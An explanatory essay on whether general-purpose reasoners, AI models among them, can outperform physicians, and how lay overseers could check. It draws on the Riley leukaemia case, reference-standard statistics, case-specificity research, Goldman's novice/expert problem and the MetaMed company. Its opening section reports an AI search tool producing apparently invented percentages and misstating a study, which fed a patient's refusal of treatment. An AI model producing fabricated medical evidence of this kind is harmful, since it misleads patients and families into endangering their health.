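# Can General-Purpose Reasoners Outperform Medical Experts, and How Could Anyone Check?

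## The question and what would count as an answer

Medical judgment includes diagnosis, choosing tests and treatments, and triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Most countries reserve these decisions for people with long training in medicine. That arrangement is now in question because researchers are comparing doctors with general-purpose AI models, which learn from text on almost every subject, and patients are consulting these models directly. The first question is whether a general-purpose reasoner, meaning a person or AI system whose abilities were not developed specifically for medicine, can give better medical judgments than a domain expert, here usually a physician. The second is how a lay overseer, someone who must accept or reject medical advice without medical training, could find out.

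A recent case shows both issues. Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells that often develops slowly. In August 2024 his oncologist told him it was time to start treatment, but Riley held off for about a year. The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that he had asked several AI tools about his cancer and sent his oncologist a report from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Riley believed that he had Richter's transformation, a rare change of the disease into a more aggressive cancer, and that the recommended drugs would make it worse. The oncologist saw no sign of the transformation in his lab results or scans. Riley's son Ben, a former lawyer, had to decide whether to believe his father or the oncologist.

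Ben Riley emailed two researchers whose work the report cited. Both answered within hours and urged his father to listen to the oncologist. One found percentages in the report that looked invented and did not recognise its summary of his own research. In his own essay, *The role of AI in the death of my father*, Riley adds that Perplexity misstated the conclusion of the study it relied on. His father eventually accepted the treatment but was by then too frail to continue it, and he died in December 2025. Riley does not think that AI killed his father, since his father feared hospitals and might have found another reason to refuse.

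Comparing the report with the papers it cited exposed a fault that would count against any adviser. The doctors' verdict on the treatment is weaker evidence on the general question, because doctors would also object to an AI that had noticed something they had missed. Families now face such situations more often. *Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions* (Flinn, 2026) describes caregivers who use general-purpose chatbots, so far mostly for referrals, scheduling and forms. It also describes open-source tools that rank cancer therapies from genetic data and that no regulator has cleared.

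### What "outperform" can mean

In June 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft, had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. That was more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians, so the physicians solved about a fifth of the cases at most. To interpret such a claim, a reader needs to know the task, the opponents, the information each side had, and the standard for a correct answer.

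The choice of task matters because skill at one task does not guarantee skill at another. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) argues that AI is strong at diagnosis while doctors remain better at weighing treatment options. In Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), a researcher whose study found AI ahead of physicians warns that a model may diagnose the disease correctly but also recommend unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

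A generalist facing a rare disease is easier to outperform than a specialist in it, and any doctor is easier to outperform without the search engine, reference works and colleagues available on an ordinary working day. The number of doctors in the comparison also matters. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model outperformed two experienced physicians on real emergency cases, but two physicians are a small sample of the profession.

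In that comparison, the model worked only from the electronic health record. This is a handicap compared with a doctor at the bedside, who can see and question the patient. It can also help, since somebody has already examined the patient and written down what seemed important. The record may also reveal the answer. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If its input includes the antibiotics that doctors had already started, it only has to detect that the doctors suspected an infection.

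Finally, every score depends on a reference standard, the answer a study treats as correct. *Test evaluation trials present different challenges for trial managers* lists the usual forms: another test such as histology (examining tissue under a microscope), a combination of tests, or the consensus of a panel. It also reports that panel members in one trial, MEDAL, could disagree even with decision rules. McKinney and colleagues add another form, the diagnostic codes already in patients' charts, which are convenient but much less rigorous.

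Some studies judge a system by whether its advice agrees with expert guidance. The share of cases in which its advice matches that of experts is called concordance, a measure also used to promote Watson for Oncology, an early AI advice service. Harvard Gazette's *Need cancer treatment advice?* (2023) reported that ChatGPT gave an "inappropriate" recommendation in one-third of cases, meaning one that departed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. According to AuntMinnie's *Are ChatGPT cancer treatment recommendations trustworthy?*, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 26 descriptions of breast, prostate and lung cancer, each worded in four ways, and scored the replies against the 2021 guidelines. Most departures by a model of that generation were probably mistakes, but the scoring had no way to record a departure that improved on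 the guideline.

### The ladder of evidence

Researchers have tested medical AI with methods that range from quick and cheap to slow and expensive. The slower, more expensive tests come closer to measuring what patients care about, but each method misses something different.

| Evidence | What counts as success | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Picking the answer in the key | Skill at gathering facts and revising a plan over several days |
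| Vignettes (written patient cases) | Naming the diagnosis or plan the case's author had in mind | The work of finding the relevant facts, which the author has already done |
| Past patient records | Matching what doctors eventually concluded | Whatever the treating doctors never asked, tested or wrote down |
| Blinded ratings | Higher marks from experts who do not know whose answer they are reading | Errors that the raters share, and sound advice that strikes them as odd |
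| Patient outcomes | Patients recover more often or suffer less harm | Rare or late harms, unless the trial is large and long |

In the lower steps, a model's training text may have included the test, a problem peculiar to AI. Published case reports are especially vulnerable to this. They also tend to describe textbook illness, whereas many real patients have ambiguous symptoms, so McKinney and colleagues suggest drawing test cases from consecutive patients. Researchers can now learn little about the leading models from exam questions, because those models have essentially mastered them.

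Blinded ratings are a process measure because they record how good a decision looks rather than what happened to the patient. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji warns that in decades of efforts to improve the quality of care, better scores on measurable processes did not necessarily bring better care. Some process measures track outcomes closely, while others became standard on weak evidence. Ranji adds that much of the evidence for AI outperforming physicians comes from simulated patients. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* makes a similar distinction between clinical validity, whether a test works in the patients of interest, and clinical utility, whether using it can improve their health.

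Patient outcomes are not the best measure for every purpose. Death matters more than almost anything else a trial could count, but so many things influence it that the effect of one piece of advice may be impossible to detect. Endpoints closer to the advice, such as whether the doctor changed a prescription, matter less but are easier to attribute to it. There is also no settled rule about how close to patient outcomes the evidence for a claim must come. MLO's *Nature editorial calls for scientific evidence validating medical AI* quotes *Nature Medicine* as saying that there is no clear agreement on the level of evidence that would make claims about medical AI credible.

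### The ceiling set by expert-made answers

If experts supply the reference standard, an adviser better than the experts loses marks wherever it improves on them. Suppose a panel answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90 of 100 cases, and researchers treat its answers as the truth. A flawless adviser would score 90%, because it would disagree with the panel in the ten cases the panel got wrong, while an adviser that copied all the panel's answers would score 100%.

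More generally, let *a* be the adviser's true accuracy and *p* the panel's, and assume that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). If the panel is right 90% of the time, an equally accurate adviser scores 82% and a perfect one scores 90%. Such a study can still show that an AI beats individual doctors, since both are scored against the same panel, but it cannot show that the AI beats the panel. And if the doctors trained in the same tradition as the panel, they will share some of its mistakes, and those mistakes will be scored as correct.

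The problem is much older than AI. BMJ's *Tarnished gold* (2012) notes that a new test's "false positive" may be a real illness that the old standard missed. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* (Omurtag and Fenton, 2012) points out that when a new method is compared with an imperfect reference, its measured accuracy can't exceed the reference's, and that this problem is greatest when the new method is far better.

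Small errors in the reference standard can make a test look less accurate than it is. McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, simulated a test on 100 sick and 100 healthy patients, then randomly misclassified 5% of the patients in the reference standard. Although the test itself had not changed, its apparent sensitivity (the share of sick patients it catches) fell from 97% to 93%, and its apparent specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) fell from 85% to 79%. With this many errors in the standard, even a perfect test would be very unlikely to meet a requirement of 99% sensitivity.

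Real panels can be less certain than that. McHugh and colleagues also examined a trial of a sepsis test in which three outside experts reviewed each of 447 patients. All three agreed with one another and with the hospital's doctors in only 290 cases. The panel reached no majority for 37 patients. Researchers can see this kind of disagreement and estimate it by asking for repeated opinions. A bias that all the experts share is harder to detect, because their agreement makes a wrong answer look reliable.

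Statistics can partly correct for an imperfect standard. Omurtag and Fenton derived equations that recover a test's true accuracy from its measured accuracy, given how common the condition is, how reliably experts read the results, and how accurate the standard is. They applied the equations to recordings of brain activity that specialists read without knowing anything about the patient, with the fully informed reading as the standard. If the standard was perfect, the blind reading had a specificity of 64%. If the standard caught only 90% of abnormal cases and cleared 98% of normal ones, the same data gave a specificity of 81%. The correction therefore requires a figure for how often the experts are wrong, which is what is in dispute when an AI disagrees with them.

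*When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?* (Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks, 2008) proposes a way around this. It advises settling cases where the old and new tests disagree with a "fair umpire", meaning further evidence that can be imperfect but must not favour either test. This evidence can be the later course of the disease or the response to treatment. Where two advisers agree, the patient gets the same care whichever one the doctor follows, so the outcome cannot be used to distinguish between them. On a yes-or-no question, every disagreement is a discordant case, in which one adviser is right and the other is wrong.

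*Comparing diagnostic tests* (Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues, 2013) turns this idea into a trial design. Every participant has both tests, and the researchers follow up only those whose results conflict. They can choose at random which result guides a participant's care. However, the method for settling conflicts must be fair to both tests. If researchers ask experts to think again only where the new test disagrees with them, every change of mind favours the new test and makes its accuracy look too high. Ethics committees may also hesitate to let chance decide whether a patient with leukaemia follows the oncologist's advice or the machine's. *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical test*, a literature review, found little formal guidance on when a new test should replace the old standard.

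### Goldman's novice and two experts

Patients and relatives cannot run trials before they decide. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked what they can do instead. He imagines a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree and has no opinions about the subject that he trusts enough to judge between them. The puzzle goes back to Plato, whose Socrates wondered whether a man could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman names five kinds of evidence that the novice might use: the arguments the experts exchange, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records.

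Arguments are hard for a novice to use because much of their content is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice can't judge whether it is true. Statements the novice can check are exoteric. Joe Riley read papers that Perplexity cited and told his son that the evidence was "crystal clear", but he lacked the training to see that the studies had little to do with his situation. Goldman thinks a novice can still use arguments indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the novice has some reason to think the first knows more, even without being able to judge the answers. He calls this a delicate matter because a practised debater can look better informed than she is. A fluent AI model can mislead a novice in the same way.

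Ben Riley relied largely on the agreement of other experts. Goldman shows with probability theory that once expert X has accepted a hypothesis, expert Y's agreement is further evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If Y would have followed X either way, Y's opinion adds nothing, so a hundred disciples of one guru count as one opinion. The same condition applies to doctors who learned from the same textbooks and to chatbots trained on much the same text. Lay people may still react strongly to agreement alone. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment with 135 adults in which a chatbot played a doctor who consulted an AI for a second opinion. Participants found the doctor more credible when the AI agreed. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier.

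Goldman treats credentials as a form of the same evidence, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. They are weak evidence against a challenger who says that the profession itself is mistaken. Conflicts of interest are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such evidence gives a reason to discount one side, but it doesn't establish that the other is right, and it doesn't help an outsider choose between them when both have something to sell.

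Goldman thinks that track record may be the novice's best source of evidence. A novice who could not judge an answer when it was given can sometimes check it later, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone standing in the street will know. In his medical example, only an expert can say beforehand which of thousands of medicines will help a patient, but an untrained observer may be able to see afterwards that the patient got better. Someone who is repeatedly right about questions with so many possible answers is unlikely to be guessing.

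This kind of evidence can also show that a reasoner outperforms experts, because answers are judged by whether the patient recovers rather than by an expert's opinion. It can even support credentials, because if a few experts have proved themselves in this way, the people they train and vouch for probably have some of the same ability.

In medicine, judging advisers by their records is difficult in practice. Goldman concedes that a novice will only occasionally know the records of the people in dispute. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply, goes further and questions whether novices can reliably reach better-justified judgments when experts conflict. Patients often recover without help or die despite good care, so Goldman's observer has to see treated patients recover faster than untreated ones, which takes many patients and a fair comparison group. A family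 sees one patient and one course of treatment, and never learns how the other course would have gone. Companies also replace their AI models frequently, so a record may belong to a version that is no longer in use. Finally, a record is evidence only about questions similar to the ones the adviser earned it on, which leaves open how similar two medical problems have to be.

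## How far medical skill transfers from one problem to another

Research on doctors suggests that skill at one medical problem predicts skill at another only when the two are very similar. This finding came from medical educators who, around 1970, hoped to identify a general method of problem solving that set the best doctors apart, so that medical schools could teach it. An intelligent outsider might have learned such a method too. Nobody found one, and many in medical education concluded that good judgment depends on knowing the particular problem. This does not necessarily prevent a general-purpose reasoner from outperforming experts, because it may also know a great deal about the particular problem.

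### The Medical Inquiry Project

*Medical Problem Solving* (1978), by Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka, reported the results of the Medical Inquiry Project at Michigan State University. The project compared experienced internists (specialists in adult medicine) whom colleagues had nominated as outstanding diagnosticians with internists they had not nominated.

Earlier researchers had asked doctors to sort cards or play a version of Twenty Questions. The Michigan group used simulated patients, actors who had learned a case and answered the doctor's questions in character. The encounter was close to an ordinary consultation, yet every doctor faced the same problem. Barrows and Tamblyn (1980) say they chose simulated patients for similar research because they offered a standardised problem; Barrows had worked briefly with Elstein and Shulman in 1969. The Michigan researchers recorded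 what the doctors asked and examined, and had them think aloud. They also used "stimulated recall", in which doctors reviewed a recording of the encounter and described what they had been thinking.

Almost all the experienced physicians formed hypotheses in the first minutes of the encounter and spent the rest of it testing them. Their textbooks had taught a different method, which Allal (1973) describes in *Training of Medical Students in a Problem-Solving Skill*, a dissertation from the project. Physicians were to collect all the facts from the history, the examination and the laboratory, and only then consider which diseases might explain them. One leading textbook warned them to struggle constantly against the bias left by recent cases. Gordon, in *Heuristic Training for Diagnostic Problem Solving Among Advanced Medical Students*, another dissertation from the project, contrasts the physicians'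 behaviour with the "Baconian ideal" of gathering facts impartially before interpreting them.

Forming and testing hypotheses looked like the method the researchers had hoped to find, except that everyone used it. *LCS: The Role and Development of Medical Knowledge in Diagnostic Expertise*, by Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues, summarises the results of this period. Experienced and inexperienced diagnosticians went through the same cycle of hypothesis and test, formed their first hypothesis after seeing about the same share of the data, and considered about as many hypotheses at once. *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization on Certain Aspects of Medical Problem Solving* (Sprafka, 1973) found that it made little difference how early people formed their first hypothesis or how many they had. What seemed to explain accuracy also changed from one problem to the next.

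The differences that did appear concerned knowledge. According to Feltovich and colleagues, the Michigan group's better physicians interpreted findings more accurately in relation to their hypotheses. Barrows's group found that more experienced physicians had different hypotheses, but not more of them. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, a 2020 review, likewise identifies the quality of the hypotheses as the difference between experts and novices.

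The Michigan comparison had a weakness, because it relied on reputation to identify the best doctors. If colleagues had nominated doctors who were confident or well liked, the two groups might have had similar ability, and the researchers would then have found no difference in method even if good diagnosticians do work differently. This objection applies less to the later comparisons of students with experienced doctors, because the experienced doctors had clearly seen more patients.

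Doctors may form their first ideas less methodically than the word "hypothesis" suggests. Allal showed eight experienced physicians films of the first four to six minutes of a consultation and asked how their ideas had arisen. Most ideas seemed to come straight from memory by association, without deliberate search. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, a history of the dispute, quotes at length a similar objection that the evaluation researcher Christine McGuire made in 1985. She doubted that labels which "pop" into a clinician's head within moments were genuine hypotheses, and thought the process was closer to matching patterns. On this view, doctors solve most of the problem by drawing on stored knowledge, before they do any reasoning that an observer could record.

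Allal also tested whether students could learn to form better early hypotheses. She randomly assigned 48 second-year medical students to three groups of 16. In three weekly sessions, two of the groups watched films of consultations, wrote down their ideas and compared them with those of the experienced physicians. One of these groups also heard recordings of the physicians explaining how they had reached their ideas. In a test the following week, the trained students produced better sets of hypotheses than the untrained group but did no better on the three other measures, and the recordings had no added benefit. This is some evidence that the skill can be taught, but Allal had built the scoring key from the same eight physicians' answers, so the students may have learned partly to answer as those physicians did.

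### Case specificity

The Michigan and Barrows groups also found that the same physician could do well on one case and badly on another. Performance on one case only weakly predicts performance on another, which researchers call case specificity. When examiners later tested doctors with long simulated cases, they found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2 between scores on different cases. Squaring those correlations shows that scores on one case accounted for between 1% and 4% of the variation in scores on another.

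*Clinical Reasoning*, a research overview, calls this dependence on content and context the field's most reproducible result. *Virtual patients in the acquisition of clinical reasoning skills*, a report of a teaching trial, goes further and concludes that generic problem-solving skills do not exist.

Because scores on different cases correlate weakly, it takes many cases to compare advisers reliably. If *r* is the average correlation between two cases, a test of *n* cases has a reliability of *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where reliability means roughly how well the total score would agree with the score on another set of *n* cases. Examiners often want a reliability of at least 0.8, which takes 16 cases if the correlation is 0.2 and 36 if it is 0.1. A patient who has seen a doctor handle two or three problems well has learned little about whether that doctor will handle the next one better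 than a colleague would. To judge doctors by their track records, as Goldman advised, the patient would need to know about many more cases.

The examinations were also a poor way to identify the best doctors, because final-year students and doctors in their first two years after graduation generally outscored practising physicians. A likely reason is that experts are often more efficient. An experienced doctor may reach the right diagnosis after a few questions and lose the marks for the questions they didn't ask.

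Researchers disagree about what causes case specificity. The simplest explanation is that each doctor knows some diseases better than others. A physician who has treated many patients with kidney disease will do well on a kidney case and may struggle with a skin case. But knowledge of the disease doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because *Clinical Reasoning* reports little consistency in a doctor's performance even across cases of the same disease.

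Kevin Eva argued in *On the Generality of Specificity* (2003) that psychologists see the same inconsistency in many kinds of human performance, which makes it doubtful that gaps in medical knowledge alone explain it. Whether doctors recall something they know may depend on how a patient describes a symptom or the order in which facts emerge. *How Specific Is Case Specificity?* (2006), by Geoffrey Norman and colleagues, examined a Canadian licensing examination that asked several questions about each case, and found that performance varied more between questions about the same case than between cases. A candidate who recognised the disease might still choose the wrong test for it, so part of what looked like variation between cases was variation between individual decisions.

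Paul Wimmers and Cha-Chi Fung argued for general skills in 2008, after analysing medical students' scores for taking a history, examining a patient and communicating across several simulated cases. The statistical model that fitted best included both general skills and case-specific knowledge, and the general skills accounted for a substantial part of the variation. Examining and communicating depend partly on manner and routine, which probably carry over more easily than diagnosis. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that no general skill exists.

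Two features of these studies also lower the correlations. First, a score on a single case is noisy, which makes performance look less consistent across cases than it is. If the scores on each case had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15. Second, everyone in these studies had been through similar selection and training. If the researchers had included people with no medical training, those people would have scored near the bottom on almost every case, and the correlations would have risen sharply. The low correlations therefore reflect the difficulty of ranking doctors against one another, and they don't tell us how large or consistent the gap could be between doctors as a group and some other kind of reasoner, whichever performs better.

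### What the specific knowledge consists of

Feltovich and colleagues tried to find out what experienced doctors know that others do not. They recruited 12 people with very different amounts of practice in pediatric cardiology, the treatment of heart disease in children. Four were medical students who had each looked after 25 to 30 children with congenital heart disease. Four were trainees with about 150 such patients. The other four were two senior fellows with about 400 patients each and two faculty members with between 5,000 and 10,000.

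All 12 worked through the same four hospital records while thinking aloud. The researchers had chosen some of the cases because early signs strongly suggested a wrong diagnosis and later evidence contradicted it. In one, the heart sounds matched an atrial septal defect, a common hole between the upper chambers, but they fitted equally well with the actual disease, in which the veins from the lungs connect to the wrong place. To reach the right diagnosis, a doctor had to know precisely what an atrial septal defect should look like, notice that other findings did not match, and consider the rarer disease as an alternative.

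The researchers expected novices to know diseases mainly in their most common forms, because those are the forms they mostly see in textbooks and on hospital wards. They also expected novices to have few mental links between similar diseases, and only a rough sense of how much the signs of a disease can vary from child to child. Performance differed consistently with experience, and the less experienced participants made recurrent errors that the researchers traced to gaps in their knowledge of diseases. The study had only four people at each level and four cases from one narrow field, so it illustrates this explanation better than it proves it. It also shows that "knowledge of the particular problem" has to include knowledge of similar diseases, because a doctor who knew everything about one disease and nothing about similar ones would still be misled by the early signs.

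### Generalists and specialists

If skill depends on such knowledge, specialists should get better results than generalists within their own field. Smetana, Landon and Bindman (2007) found 49 studies from 1980 to early 2005 that compared the outcomes of generalists' and specialists' patients with a single condition. Specialists did better in 24 studies and generalists in four. Thirteen found no difference, in seven the result varied by outcome, and in one it depended on the physician's experience.

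Specialists thus did better overall, but only about half the studies clearly favoured them, and their advantage may be smaller than it looks because patients do not reach specialists at random. Generalists and cardiologists, for example, treat substantially different patients in different settings. Researchers who ignore these differences may credit the doctor with an outcome that was due to the patient's better health or the hospital's better resources. Smetana and colleagues judged that 58% of the studies favouring specialists had dealt adequately with patient selection, compared with 71% of the studies that found no difference or favoured generalists. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

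The reviewers checked whether the 49 studies had considered four features of the doctor or practice that could affect results: membership of an integrated health system, the physician's experience, support from information technology, and programmes for managing patients' care. The studies had considered these features in only 17 of 196 possible instances. Those that favoured specialists considered them in 3% of instances, compared with 15% for those that found no difference or favoured generalists, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Some of what the studies attributed to specialist knowledge may therefore have come from the clinics where specialists work.

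The review does not show how well someone without medical training would do, because the generalists were doctors with years of training who, outside a study, can refer cases that puzzle them. It also did not cover patients with several illnesses at once. A generalist's breadth might matter more for these patients, because a treatment that suits one condition can make another worse.

### Formulas against clinicians

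Another line of research compared trained people with statistical formulas, which give a few recorded facts about a person fixed weights and add them up. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) summarises the findings that the American psychologist Paul Meehl published in a 1954 book. About 20 studies had compared how well human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and reoffending. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. Meehl thought that clinicians went wrong partly because they neglected base rates, meaning how common an outcome is among people in general.

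In 2000, William Grove and colleagues updated the evidence with a meta-analysis, combining the results of 136 earlier comparisons of clinical judgment with "mechanical" prediction, which is any fixed procedure for turning data into a forecast. Most of the comparisons came from psychology and medicine. According to Kahneman and Klein, the mechanical method did better in 63 studies (46%), the two were about equal in 65 (48%), and the clinicians did better in eight (6%). The mechanical method did especially well on some medical tasks, including detecting throat infections and diagnosing gastrointestinal disorders.

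On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate, a modest advantage. Depending on the method of analysis, Grove and colleagues found that formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. But a formula that only matches a clinician still has some advantage, because it costs much less and isn't affected by fatigue.

Defenders of clinical judgment object that the comparisons did not give clinicians their normal information. A doctor who receives a folder of test scores cannot question the patient, and the skill may lie in that questioning. The evidence is mixed. In most of the eight studies in which clinicians beat the formula, they had more data than the formula, which suggests that extra information can help. But Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview. An interview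 may give a clinician many vivid details that have little to do with the outcome.

A better objection is that formulas leave out rare facts that matter. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a certain night, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. Medicine has many such facts, such as an allergy, a recent journey or a drug that another doctor prescribed. Meehl accepted the point but warned that clinicians tend to see such exceptions too often.

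Many of the medical formulas also relied, like an AI model that works from patient records, on observations from a trained person who had already examined the patient. Their results show that a fixed rule can combine those observations better than a doctor does, but not that the observations could be made without a doctor.

Consistency explains much of the formulas' success. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, who in 1970 asked 29 clinicians to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on 11 scales of a personality test. For each clinician, Goldberg calculated the weights that best reproduced that person's judgments, then applied those weights to new cases. These statistical copies were almost always more accurate than the clinicians themselves. The copies contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, so their only advantage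 was that they applied the same policy every time.

Within medical diagnosis, the formulas have a weaker record. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) considered only studies that had tested a diagnostic rule and clinicians' judgment on the same patients against an objective standard. It found few such studies, and the rules were rarely superior. Usually one method missed fewer cases of disease while the other cleared more people, correctly or incorrectly. No rule both missed fewer cases and cleared more people than the clinicians it was compared with. A single accuracy figure treats all errors as equal, but a rule that makes fewer mistakes overall may be the worse choice if more of its mistakes are missed heart attacks.

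The two reviews are compatible. Grove and colleagues counted forecasts of human behaviour as well as diagnoses, and behaviour such as reoffending or changing jobs is hard for anyone to predict. The signs used in diagnosis are often stronger, so doctors can learn more from experience.

### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein give a general account of that difference. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgment is often wrong, while Klein had studied people whose intuition is often right, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. They expected to disagree but largely agreed about when to trust an expert's intuition.

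They adopt the psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition. Something in the situation brings back information from memory, which supplies the answer. This requires an environment with stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next, which they call high validity. People must also be able to learn these relationships through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both requirements. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests were positive, although at first they could not explain how. When researchers asked them about specific incidents, they identified a range of signs, some not yet in the medical literature.

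Kahneman and Klein classify medicine as an environment of fairly high validity, but feedback can still teach the wrong lesson. They repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his predictions by feeling the patients' tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself. Anyone who judged him only by whether his predictions came true would have been impressed.

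In a 1992 survey of professions, the psychologist James Shanteau listed those in which researchers had found real expertise and those in which they had found poor performance. Physicians appear on both lists. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some tasks in a job and unskilled at others, and they think most professions are like this. This fits well with case specificity, and it is dangerous because people can't reliably sense when they have moved from a task they are skilled at to one they are not. Their confidence depends largely on whether the available information forms a consistent story, even if that information is poor. A lay overseer should therefore give little weight to how sure an adviser sounds. It is more useful to ask how often the adviser has dealt with this kind of decision and how soon the results became known.

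The same framework explains when formulas outperform people. They have an advantage when the signs are weak, because people have trouble detecting weak patterns and applying them consistently, and when the signs are so reliable that the main risk is a lapse of attention. Between these extremes, experience can be very valuable. Kahneman and Klein note that the studies in Meehl's tradition have not found clinicians missing a strong sign that a formula detected. They add that a formula needs a suitable list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar past cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. The case of a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses may meet none of these requirements.

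### Does the outsider have to lose?

The evidence varies greatly in quality across the steps of the argument from case specificity to the conclusion that a general-purpose reasoner cannot match a doctor. The steps are that medical skill does not transfer between problems, that good judgment therefore comes from specific knowledge and hardly at all from general reasoning, that people acquire this knowledge only through medical training and practice, and that an outsider therefore lacks it.

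It is well established that skill at one problem transfers poorly to others among people with medical training. This counts against doctors as well as outsiders. Suppose a doctor is right 95% of the time on familiar cases, which are half the total, and 65% of the time on the rest, for an average of 80%. An adviser that was right 85% of the time on both halves would be better overall but worse on the familiar cases. Health systems reduce the problem of unfamiliar cases by referring patients to specialists.

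The claim that general reasoning contributes little has weaker support. The Michigan researchers found that their better and worse doctors reasoned in much the same way. A factor that everyone in a study shares cannot explain the differences between them, but it may still be essential to what they all do. Height matters in basketball, even though it does little to explain who scores most among players who are all very tall. Everyone in these studies could form and test a hypothesis, so the studies cannot show how people would have done without that ability, or what a reasoner with much more of it could have done with the same knowledge.

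None of this research tested whether medical training is the only source of the necessary knowledge. The question seldom arose because, for most of history, there was hardly any other way to acquire it. The formulas are a partial counterexample, since they matched or beat clinicians in 128 of Grove and colleagues' 136 studies without any medical training. But each formula is highly specialized. One that detects throat infections is useless for predicting suicide attempts, and its builders needed past cases with known outcomes for that exact task. Formulas therefore support the view that performance depends on specific knowledge, but they also show that this knowledge need not take the form of a person's experience.

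The final step, that the outsider lacks the knowledge, is true of most lay people but may not hold for a large language model, which has learned from an enormous quantity of medical text. The case-specificity findings don't imply that such a model must do worse than people who have each mastered a smaller part of the subject. The older research does suggest where it may be weak. Feltovich and colleagues' novices had learned diseases in their textbook form, and they needed to see many patients to learn how far real cases depart from it. Some of what the neonatal nurses knew had never been written down. A reasoner trained on text could have the novice's weakness in some areas while knowing far more rare diseases than any doctor, and only tests on a wide range of ordinary patients would reveal this pattern.

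If the knowledge that matters is specific, a human outsider with one sick relative, by contrast, does not need to learn all of medicine. They can spend weeks reading about a single disease, which is more time than most doctors can give to one patient. The hard part is knowing which disease to read about. Joe Riley studied Richter's transformation in detail, but his oncologist saw no sign that he had it. In the garden-path cases, people were misled in a similar way by an early answer that seemed to fit. To reject it, they needed to know about several other diseases, including some that a person who had read only about the first would have had no reason to look up.

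## MetaMed: medical research by outsiders, 2012 to 2015

MetaMed was a New York company that sold medical research to people with serious or puzzling illnesses. An outsider's main advantage is the time to read about a single patient's problem, and MetaMed tried to turn that into a business. Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, an artificial intelligence research organisation, founded it in 2012 with Jaan Tallinn, Zvi Mowshowitz and Nevin Freeman. Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, became chairman, and Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, became chief executive. The company opened to the public in March 2013 with $500,000 from a funding round led by the investor Peter Thiel, and by April 2015 it had gone out of business.

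Frank (2015) reports in *Come With Us If You Want to Live* that MetaMed's staff included young people who had learned to argue on LessWrong, an online forum about how to reason well. Vassar told him that the company could save many lives but that it was "not really about medicine". Vassar cared more about showing that reason works, and for that MetaMed needed results that other people could check.

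### The case for outsiders

The founders believed that people good at weighing evidence could improve on standard care, even with little medical training. Tallinn gave one argument for this in Xconomy's *The 600-Hour Data Dilemma For Healthcare*. More than 500,000 medical articles appear each year, and a general practitioner who spent five minutes on each new article about primary care would need 600 hours a month, or about 20 hours a day. Tallinn wanted doctors to share the work with researchers, statisticians and mathematicians.

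A second argument concerned statistics. A 2013 LessWrong post announcing MetaMed opened with the claim that 85% of doctors cannot solve simple word problems about probability. In a typical problem, 1% of patients have a disease, and a test detects 90% of those who have it but also gives a positive result in 9% of those who don't. Among 1,000 patients, nine of the ten with the disease test positive, and so do about 89 of the 990 without it. A patient who tests positive therefore has only about a 9% chance of having the disease, although many people guess 90%.

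If doctors do make this mistake, patients still may not need a team of outsiders to correct it. One commenter suggested that laboratories could simply tell doctors how likely a patient with a positive result is to have the disease. Another pointed out that this likelihood depends on how common the disease is among similar patients, so a laboratory would have to supply a small table of figures, which would still be much cheaper than a research report.

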